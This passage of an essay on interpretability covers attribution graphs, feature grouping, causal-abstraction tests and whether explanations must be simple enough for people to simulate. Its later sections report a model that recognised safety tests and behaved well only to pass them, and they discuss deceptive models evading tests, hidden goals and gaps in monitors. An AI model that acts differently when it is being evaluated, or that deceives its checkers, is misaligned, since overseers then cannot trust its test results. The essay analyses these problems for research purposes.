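Avoiding interactions can also require more parts and more steps. A feature in an attribution graph adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the feature's totals for the first two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. So picking out only the sums that equal 5 takes more than one step. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has intermediate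 features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feed into features for the answer.

Holding attention fixed for the prompt being explained keeps the inputs to each feature additive. The result has been compared to approximating a curve with a straight line at one point, which is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

The reason for stopping at pairs is that two interacting inputs are safely within the human limit found in the bar-graph experiment, though that experiment didn't test models of this kind. The apartment experiments did test an additive model, and people did badly when it had eight weights, so removing interactions doesn't help much if too many terms are left.

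### From 1,182 features to one sentence

Grouping reduces how many things a reader has to hold in mind at once. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" in a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group". The features responded to the word in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word's first letter, so the researchers treated the three as one supernode. The differences between the features might have mattered in a prompt about digital watches.

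Lindsey and colleagues simplified Claude 3.5 Haiku's pruned graph for the Dallas prompt until it could be described in a sentence. They labelled the features and grouped those that played similar roles. In their summary, the "Dallas" group promotes the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group promotes a group for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" group and the group for saying a capital both promote "say Austin", and the "Dallas" group also connects directly to the answer.

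The stages are easiest to count in Gemma 2 2B, where Birardi and Paulo compared groups that people had made to groups that their own software produced.

| Stage | Features shown | Components for the reader | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned graph | 1,182 | 1,182 | — | — |
| Automatic groups | 458 | 8 | 83% | 53% |
| People's groups | 21 | 5 | 70% | 30% |
| One sentence | — | 3 | — | — |

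The sentence might be "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas, then names the capital of Texas." Its three components are the city, the state and the answer. We can treat the request for a capital as fixed, because it is the same in every question of this form.

The software's version has only three more groups than the people's version, but it includes more than 20 times as many features and captures considerably more of the influence. Adding features to an existing group gives the reader nothing more to remember as long as the label still fits, so groups can make an explanation more faithful without making it longer. The sentence is the easiest version to remember, but it leaves out the shortcut.

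### Grouping features automatically

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that no automatic method they had tried could produce all the groupings they needed. By 2026, several systems could produce useful groupings.

Birardi and Paulo's software checks when each feature is active on a few extra prompts. One feature was most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the other prompts it was active on whatever word came just before "capital". The software therefore labelled it as a feature for saying "capital" rather than for the word "is".

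*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which outputs they raise or lower. It avoids grouping neurons with opposite effects, which would partly cancel. One language model then describes each group, and another uses only the description to predict which words will activate the group and which outputs it will promote. Each description is scored by how well these predictions match the real values.

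On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt, ADAG's descriptions of what activates each group scored about as well as a human expert's (average correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78), and its descriptions of the effects on the output scored higher (0.81 versus 0.65). But ADAG had an advantage because it generated 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the best score.

When Arora and colleagues removed a whole group labelled "capital city first token", Llama 3.1 8B answered "Texas" instead of "Austin", as you would expect from the label. Removing most of the other groups had little effect. The full analysis has 64 groups, a number the researchers chose by hand, so automatic grouping doesn't by itself make an explanation small enough to simulate.

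Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, asking a language model to sort written descriptions of the features into groups. To test the groups, they had a second language model read a description of one group and pick which of ten features belonged to it. The second model was right 81% of the time for automatic groups about the same size as people's groups, 67% for people's groups, and 22% for random groups.

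This test measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains anything, so a group of features for commas could do very well. In a more useful test, suppressing the group for the state or country made the correct capital less likely, and strengthening it made the correct capital more likely. The system did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too broad to show how the model reached its answers.

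Automatic grouping costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. At that price, Patel and colleagues could group 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, have a language model pick out the ten most interesting, and read only those. They found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active in a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", although the sentence didn't mention water. The model being explained then completed the name of a river.

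### Whose categories are they?

A group called "Texas" is easy to understand because people already know what Texas is. Pafla and colleagues object that researchers often supply such categories themselves and then mistake them for the model's own.

Feature groups and labels can be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in their "Michael Jordan" group because it was active on Jordan's name, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They also mislabelled features in their study of addition. They thought one represented sums ending in 5, but it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Most of the examples they had looked at fitted both labels.

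Researchers can easily tell which of those two labels is right by testing an input for which they make different predictions. The feature should be active for 7 + 8 if it represents sums ending in 5, but not if it represents 6 + 9. Even a label that passes this test may describe something that doesn't affect the answer. To rule that out, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the answer changes.

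Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any changes. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been only a convenient name for unrelated features, replacing it with "California" would have been very unlikely to produce that state's capital.

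Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger change, so the label "state" may describe the group better than a broader one such as "place".

Birardi and Paulo ran this kind of swap on a much larger scale in Gemma 2 2B and compared their groups of features with random sets that had the same number in each layer. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

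| Type of question | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Swapping the most influential features, regardless of their labels, worked for only 4.2% of the pairs of states. So the labelled groups contain something the model uses that is missing from random features and from features chosen only for their influence. The objection still partly applies to paintings, where swapping the labelled groups usually failed.

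Even a successful swap doesn't prove that a category is the only reasonable one, because someone else might divide the same features differently and also predict the effects correctly. That isn't a serious problem for a reader who wants to predict the effect of a change, since either set of categories would give the right answer.

### Testing a short explanation

Tests like these become more systematic if we write the short explanation as a causal model of its own. A short explanation is a causal abstraction of a network if it responds to interventions in the same way. Researchers first need a mapping, $\tau$, which says what in the network corresponds to each variable in the explanation. If $N_i(x)$ is the state of the network after input $x$ and intervention $i$, and $M$ is the short explanation, then the two must satisfy

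$$\tau(N_i(x)) = M_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input and intervention that the explanation covers. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the explanation.

The Dallas explanation is a simple example with three variables. The city determines the state, which determines the answer. A rival explanation is that the model has memorised which capital goes with each city. In that case, the model may still represent the state, but it doesn't use it to answer.

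| Test | If the state determines the answer | If the city determines the answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about Dallas | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Ask about Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Ask about Dallas, but change the state to California | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |

Ordinary questions can't distinguish the two explanations, however many we ask. The intervention refutes the second one and agrees with the first.

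But changing the state doesn't confirm that the answer depends only on the state. Suppose the state adds 3 points to its capital, and a memorised link from Dallas adds 1 point to Austin. When we ask about Dallas and change the state to California, Sacramento gets 3 points and Austin gets 1, so the model still answers "Sacramento". To detect the memorised link, we can remove the state without putting another in its place. Austin should then still be ahead by 1 point, whereas it should have no lead if the answer depends only on the state.

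When Arora and colleagues removed a group labelled "Dallas Texas" from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, but it was still the most likely answer. The model may have a shortcut to the answer, or other groups may also represent Texas. The second most likely answer was "Oklahoma", a neighbouring state, so some information about the location had probably survived. Someone who had read only the one-sentence explanation would have expected a larger drop.

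Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. A more accurate sentence would be "The model mostly works out that Dallas is in Texas and names the capital of Texas, but Dallas also suggests Austin directly." This sentence is slightly longer but still involves only three variables.

Birardi and Paulo's 72.8% success rate is good evidence that the labels are right, but it isn't the success rate of the two-step explanation. They tried several strengths and counted a swap as successful if it worked with any combination of the city, state and answer features. Replacing the features for "Austin" with features for "Sacramento" could produce "Sacramento" even if the model made no use of the state.

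The way researchers make the change also guarantees some effects. Lindsey and colleagues' method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so some features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts. They therefore put more weight on changes in the model's answers.

### Showing a little at a time

Even an accurate explanation with few groups can be hard to follow if it is shown all at once. The pulley experiments suggest presenting one path from start to finish before adding another, since people tend to work through a mechanism in order. For the Dallas prompt, that means showing the path through Texas first, then the request for a capital, then the shortcut. The order of the paths matters less than showing clearly where they meet, so that readers don't stop after the first one.

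A layered view lets readers choose how much detail they see. They could start with the sentence, open it to see the five groups, then open "Texas" to see its features. This works best when most connections are inside the groups, as in Simon's building with thick walls between the rooms. If a feature in one group connects strongly to features in several other groups, readers can't safely leave those groups closed.

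Writing down intermediate results saves readers from having to remember them. This table shows two changes that Lindsey and colleagues made to the Dallas prompt.

| Group | Suppress "Dallas" | Suppress "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | weaker | about the same |
| Say a capital | about the same | weaker |
| Say Austin | weaker | weaker |

Readers can cover a column, predict it from the summary and check their answers. Each column covers a single change, so a wrong answer shows which connection they misunderstood. A question that changed both the city and the type of answer would be harder and reveal less about where they went wrong.

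The evidence for these presentation choices comes almost entirely from psychology studies of people working with pulleys, computer programs and rule sets, not people reading about neural networks. The software for attribution graphs already lets researchers follow one path at a time, but the existence of this feature is not evidence that it improves their predictions.

The evidence for pruning, sparse training, cross-layer features and grouping does come from neural networks. The studies show that explanations became smaller or that interventions worked, but they hardly ever test whether readers understood the explanations better. The work on the bracket circuit comes closest to such a test, but the people making the predictions were the researchers who had studied the circuit.

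### Checking an explanation before publishing it

A researcher could combine both kinds of evidence by testing the explanation on the network and on people:

1. Write down the question the explanation should answer, and list some changes whose effects a reader should be able to predict. Include a few that should have no effect on the answer.
2. Choose the groups and labels, then write down what the explanation predicts for each change before making any of them.
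3. Find the component with the most inputs that jointly affect it. If there are more than three, look for an intermediate component that splits the step in two. If the network doesn't have one, write out the combinations instead of inventing one.
4. Make the changes in the original network. Include at least one for which a plausible rival explanation predicts something different, and compare the results with changes to random features from the same layers. Report every strength and layer tried, not just the ones that worked.
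5. Measure completeness for the diagram that readers will see. The score for the pruned graph behind it will usually be higher.
6. Give the explanation to people who haven't worked on it, and ask them about one change at a time. Give the same questions to a second group without the explanation. Record both whether people correctly work out what the explanation implies and whether their answers are right about the network.
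7. If people misread the explanation, shorten its paths, split its hardest step or show more intermediate results. If they read it correctly but the network does something else, add what is missing. Then test it again with new changes and new readers, and publish the changes it still gets wrong alongside it.

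## Whether a person must be able to simulate the explanation

The checklist for publishing an explanation is based on the assumption that a person should be able to simulate it. Some critics think any explanation short enough to simulate must misdescribe the network or leave out nearly everything it has learned. Others think nobody needs to simulate an explanation, because software can check it, an AI system can read it, or methods for examining a network's internals are useful even when nobody understands the network.

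### What a complete explanation would have to contain

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions can't all hold at once: an AI system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. Because "interpret" is hard to define mathematically, the proof requires the explanation to be short instead, on the grounds that people can read and remember only a limited amount.

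Their theorem relates three quantities, which we can measure in bits. One is how badly the system performs. If $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct output $y$ for an input $x$, its log perplexity is $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$. A probability of 1/8 gives a log perplexity of 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

Another is the length of the explanation, $\ell(e_x)$. A completely faithful explanation $e_x$ must let a fixed program calculate the probability of every possible output for $x$ to any desired precision.

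The last is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern that a program could use to shorten them.

The theorem is roughly

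$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(e_X)] \gtrsim \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs and correct outputs in the environment. The wavy sign hides a constant and a small term that depends on the explanation's length (about 20 bits for an explanation of 1,000 bits).

The proof makes the explanation part of a program. Given a completely faithful explanation, a computer can work out the probability of every output and lay the outputs end to end along a line, each taking up a length equal to its probability. A point inside the correct output's stretch is then enough to identify it. Longer stretches need fewer binary digits, so specifying the point takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation, those digits and a fixed decoding program together form a program that produces the correct output. This program can't be shorter than the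 shortest one that does so, which gives the inequality.

Suppose a system's only job is to recite a directory of a million random seven-digit phone numbers, which contains about 23 million bits of information. If the system recites it perfectly, its log perplexity is 0, and a complete explanation must be about 23 million bits long because it has to include, in effect, the directory. We could halve the explanation's length by describing a worse system that guesses half the digits, but the log perplexity would rise by as many bits as we saved.

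Suzuki and Wang's theorem shows that short explanations of some systems must be incomplete, but not that they are false. "Dallas suggests Texas, and Texas suggests Austin" can be true of a model even though it doesn't give the probability the model assigns to "Houston". The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate ones to future work. They recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and they want regulators to assume that explanations will always leave something out.

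The theorem also applies to a complete explanation of the output for a single input. This poses little threat to attribution graphs when the output is one word, because the minimum length for the explanation is then very small. A program can pick any word from a list of 100,000 in about 17 bits, so the minimum would be no more than two or three letters, give or take the constant. It could be much higher for long outputs, or if we count the network's internal activations as part of the output, as Suzuki and Wang allow.

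We also can't tell how long an explanation the theorem requires for a real system, because nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. Entropy, a more familiar measure of unpredictability, can't replace complexity here, because the average log perplexity is always at least as large as the entropy, so the inequality would hold even with no explanation. The theorem requires a long explanation only when the system can predict outputs that no short program could produce, as with the phone directory. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program could produce ordinary language either, since nobody could write a program that generated good text before large language models.

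An explanation must be short for a person to be able to simulate it, but being short isn't enough. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, someone who read day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year, so a network with 7 billion weights of 4 bits each would take seven years to read. An explanation that took only an afternoon to read could still be much too large to simulate.

Some rules that fit in one sentence take too many steps to simulate mentally. One such rule starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111. Each step involves only one number, so the rule is well within the limit on variables, but hardly anyone could do all 111 steps in their head. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so the theorem can't distinguish a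 rule like this from one that people can use.

### Behaviour with no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that what a network learns usually has no useful short description. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried. They think any short list would leave out rules that still matter a great deal.

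Suppose a game has a million rules, ordered from the most useful to the least. If each rule is worth half as much as the one before, the first ten give a player 99.9% of the possible benefit. If the second rule is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the first ten give 20% and the first thousand give only 52%. A short explanation therefore works well only in the first case.

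Lillicrap and Kording expect most of what people know about the world to resemble the second case, because so much of it is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and the ones in a famous song are red. We can't derive any of these facts from the others. They also report that researchers could not readily compress photo-recognition networks below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed networks made no sense to people. They recommend studying how a network learns, which takes fewer than 100 lines of code to describe.

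That is good advice for someone who wants to build a different network. But we can't tell from the training code what this network will do if we switch off its features for Texas, which is the kind of question in Premise 1.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about size in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model takes up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. They also worry that a short explanation will leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

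But the terabytes contain everything the model can do. A researcher may want to explain only one behaviour, and that explanation doesn't have to cover the rest. Small explanations can also reveal rare cases, as the bracket circuit did with long nested lists.

Training can also replace a long list of cases with something more compact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly starts getting new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler when this happens, by measures such as the length of its shortest description. But the best-known cases are small networks that learn arithmetic, so they don't show how much of a large language model has a compact description.

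Explaining selected behaviours is a good reply to the argument about size, but it depends on how the behaviours are selected. Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The behaviours people most want to understand, such as deception, may be among the rest. Researchers can also define a behaviour too narrowly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers took months to find the components involved in one task. Those components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

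They conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent" and that researchers should work from the top down. Just as meteorologists study pressure instead of individual molecules, interpretability researchers could study patterns across many neurons instead of circuits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disagrees about the returns and says the number of success stories is rising fast.

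Top-down explanations can be small. For example, the explanation that one pattern of activity makes a model more honest has fewer components than an attribution graph. Researchers can use interventions to test separately whether it is faithful. Lillicrap and Kording caution that temperature summarises a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. The same could be true of features in a network.

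*The Limited Upside of Interpretability*, a forum post, raises the possibility that advanced AI systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. The rule about halving and tripling numbers may also be irreducible. Yet we know without running it that it will never produce two odd numbers in a row, because tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number. The post similarly accepts that coarse models of a complex system could make reliable predictions of limited scope. One such prediction about the right behavior may be all a safety researcher needs.

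### Proofs and estimates that software can check

A person may not need to follow an explanation if software can check it. In their work on compact proofs, Gross and colleagues use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about its behavior.

For example, suppose a network takes ten digits as input, and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 100. Testing every possible input would take 10 billion runs. But suppose we have an explanation in which the output is the sum of ten separate effects, one for each digit. Software can check this against the weights, and a wrong explanation would fail the check. The software can then find the largest effect in each position and add up those ten effects, which requires only 100 numbers, one for each possible digit in each position.

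People can trust this proof without simulating the network, but someone has to understand what it proves. The result doesn't apply if someone types a letter instead of a digit, and it doesn't establish whether an output of 100 is safe. People also have to trust the checking software, although they can reuse it for many proofs and examine it more carefully than they could each network. The harder problem is that many claims we care about have no precise statement. Before software could prove that a model never deceives its users, someone would have to define deception in terms of the model's inputs, outputs and activations, and others would have to be able to judge whether the definition was right.

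The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed heuristic explanations for cases where a full proof isn't feasible. Roughly, software that uses such an explanation assumes that two quantities are unrelated unless the explanation gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose two safety filters each miss one harmful request in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one harmful request in 10,000. But if both rely on a component that fails on one harmful request in 200, they will miss the same request at least 50 times as often.

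Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation leaves out one connection. A person therefore needs to know which connections someone has looked for, and should compare the estimate with measured failures where possible. In the example, the person needs to understand the two filters and the component they share. This arrangement is easy to simulate even if the filters are enormous.

### AI systems that read explanations for us

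*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes software that develops models for AI agents to read. Its interpretability tests use language models as readers, and the developed models that scored well on these tests tended to be more useful to agents in later work. The paper acknowledges that the scores may not show how well a person could follow the same models. This limitation matters less here than in a user study where a language model replaces a person, because the intended reader is an AI system.

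But a person who relies on the AI system's reading needs a reason to believe it. One test is to have the system predict the effects of randomly chosen changes to the network, then make the changes. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting 300 predictions in a row right. So 300 correct predictions are good evidence that it is usually right about changes of that kind. They are much weaker evidence about rare events, because 300 random tests have only a 3% chance of including something that happens in one case out of 10,000.

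The system could also make things up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, raises this problem for language models that describe another network's activations in words. The description may mention thoughts the network never had, and nobody can trace the description back to specific parts of the activations. A deceptive system could also answer the test questions honestly and lie about something else.

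For these reasons, AI readers seem most useful for finding things that people can then check. Patel and colleagues, for example, read only the ten graphs that a language model had picked out of 1,000, so they had to be able to follow only those ten. But nobody would know if the model had overlooked something important in the other 990.

### Explanation by conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model explains itself in conversation. The model takes the initiative, tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and adjusts its explanation over many turns. In one of their imagined examples, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and makes up puzzles to teach a new concept gradually.

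In a conversation like this, the model could fit its explanation to the person's small working memory. It could describe a ratchet and its pin as one component to a clockmaker and as two to everyone else, and it could wait until the person understood one path before describing the next. Both methods would keep the explanation within the human limit, so they are hardly an objection to Premise 2.

It is hard to know whether the model's answers are true. Kim and colleagues accept that conversations may miss important behaviour, and that methods for looking inside the network may be better for high-stakes uses and for models that might deceive people. They also suggest combining these methods with conversation in "open-model surgery". Researchers would change a component and ask the model to explain the effect, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would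 have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers could see. To detect the deception, the researchers would need to know what each change should do, which requires an explanation they can simulate.

Pafla and colleagues show why a fluent answer isn't enough. In their imaginary clinic, which uses a points score to decide which patients to fast-track, the staff later add a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if a patient's troponin were normal instead of raised and nothing else changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking the patient. This sounds sensible, but it is too vague to turn out wrong. With the points score, the doctor could work out that the patient would drop from 2.5 points to 1.5, below the threshold.

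Two people who talk to the same model may also come away with different explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model end the conversation by writing a report that other people can check and discuss. That would help, but as with any explanation, readers would need to be able to follow the report, and someone would need to test it on the network.

It is also hard to measure how well a conversation works, because the person's replies are part of the method. The simplest test is whether people predict the model better afterwards. In Hong and Roth's experiment, reading a model's explanations made volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate, so asking people whether a conversation helped would probably be misleading.

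### Useful with little understanding

Interpretability methods may also be useful when nobody understands the network well. Nanda and colleagues defend this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Their team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but found their progress disappointing. They now choose tasks with measurable results and try the simplest methods first.

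Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern that they could add to or subtract from the model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers typically make one by taking the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When the Anthropic team subtracted a vector for recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

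The vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, one of the main methods for finding features, did no better. The Google DeepMind team conclude that "partial understanding sufficed".

That seems right, but the researchers did have a small explanation, which is that the model behaves better because it recognises a test. Anyone can work out from this that weakening the recognition should make the behaviour worse. They can also see how the experiment could go wrong, since subtracting a vector might cause bad behaviour for some unrelated reason. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract random vectors of the same size. If the rate of bad behaviour stayed at 0%, the disturbance alone would be a less likely cause of that behaviour in the original experiment.

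The pragmatic programme also includes tests of understanding. In a study by Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. In other tasks, researchers must predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, or what will happen if they remove a particular direction from its activations. Premise 1 requires much the same thing.

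Some critics think the programme will still crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if methods that look inside a network must compete with simpler ones on practical tasks, researchers will drop methods that teach them something in favour of those that score well. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. Another replies that most progress comes from small steps.

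The Google DeepMind team's own experience supports measuring results. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a network's activations, and found it hard to say what the improvements meant. When they turned to practical tasks, they expected classifiers built on the resulting features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. If the team hadn't tested this prediction, they might have gone on believing that the features gave them a better understanding.

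### When prediction or detection is enough

We can often judge a detector without knowing how it works. If it has to flag harmful requests, we can count how many it catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, so a method designed to help people understand a network isn't always the best choice for detection.

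The counts are reliable only if future requests resemble the ones in the test. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda has also said that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be valuable if researchers filled the gaps with other techniques. Suppose a harmful plan depends on one concept, which the model uses five times. If the monitor recognises the concept and its misses are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing it all five times. But there is a 1 in 10 chance that the monitor doesn't recognise the concept at all, and then it will miss the concept however often the model uses it.

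| Purpose | What we need to know | What a person has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Flag harmful requests | How often the detector is wrong | The test results |
| Search thousands of graphs | Whether the finds are real, and how many it misses | The graphs it picks out |
| Suppress a behaviour during a test | Whether the change has side effects | What the change should and shouldn't affect |
| Rely on a proof about a network | What the proof covers | The claim and its assumptions |
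| Predict behaviour in conditions nobody can test | Why the network behaves as it does | The part of the mechanism that matters there |
| Challenge a decision | The reason, and what would have changed it | The mechanism behind that decision |

The bank that decides loans by postcode shows the difference between the first purpose and the last. If the bank only wants to forecast how many loans it will approve next month, the income rule is enough, as long as applicants keep living in the same districts. But a well-paid applicant who moved to a poorer district and was refused needs to know that the network used the postcode. They can't learn this from the income rule or from a certificate that the network is 99% accurate. A regulator that believes the network is unfair also needs to know what to tell the bank to change.

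The person who follows the mechanism doesn't have to be the applicant, and no one person has to follow all of it. A team can divide a network among its members, as engineers do with an aircraft, if the parts have few connections to one another. Each member has to follow one part, and someone has to follow how the parts affect one another. If a part behaves differently depending on the state of ten others, dividing the work won't make those interactions any easier to simulate.

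Deception is the hardest case in the table, because a model that recognises tests can pass all of them. A deception detector must be trained on known examples, and the most worrying examples are those nobody has caught. An AI reader might be wrong or untrustworthy, and a proof needs a definition of deception, and people have not yet agreed on one. If a person can follow how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, they can at least predict what should happen when that recognition is removed, and then check that prediction. But the model might still behave well during tests for another reason that the explanation leaves out.
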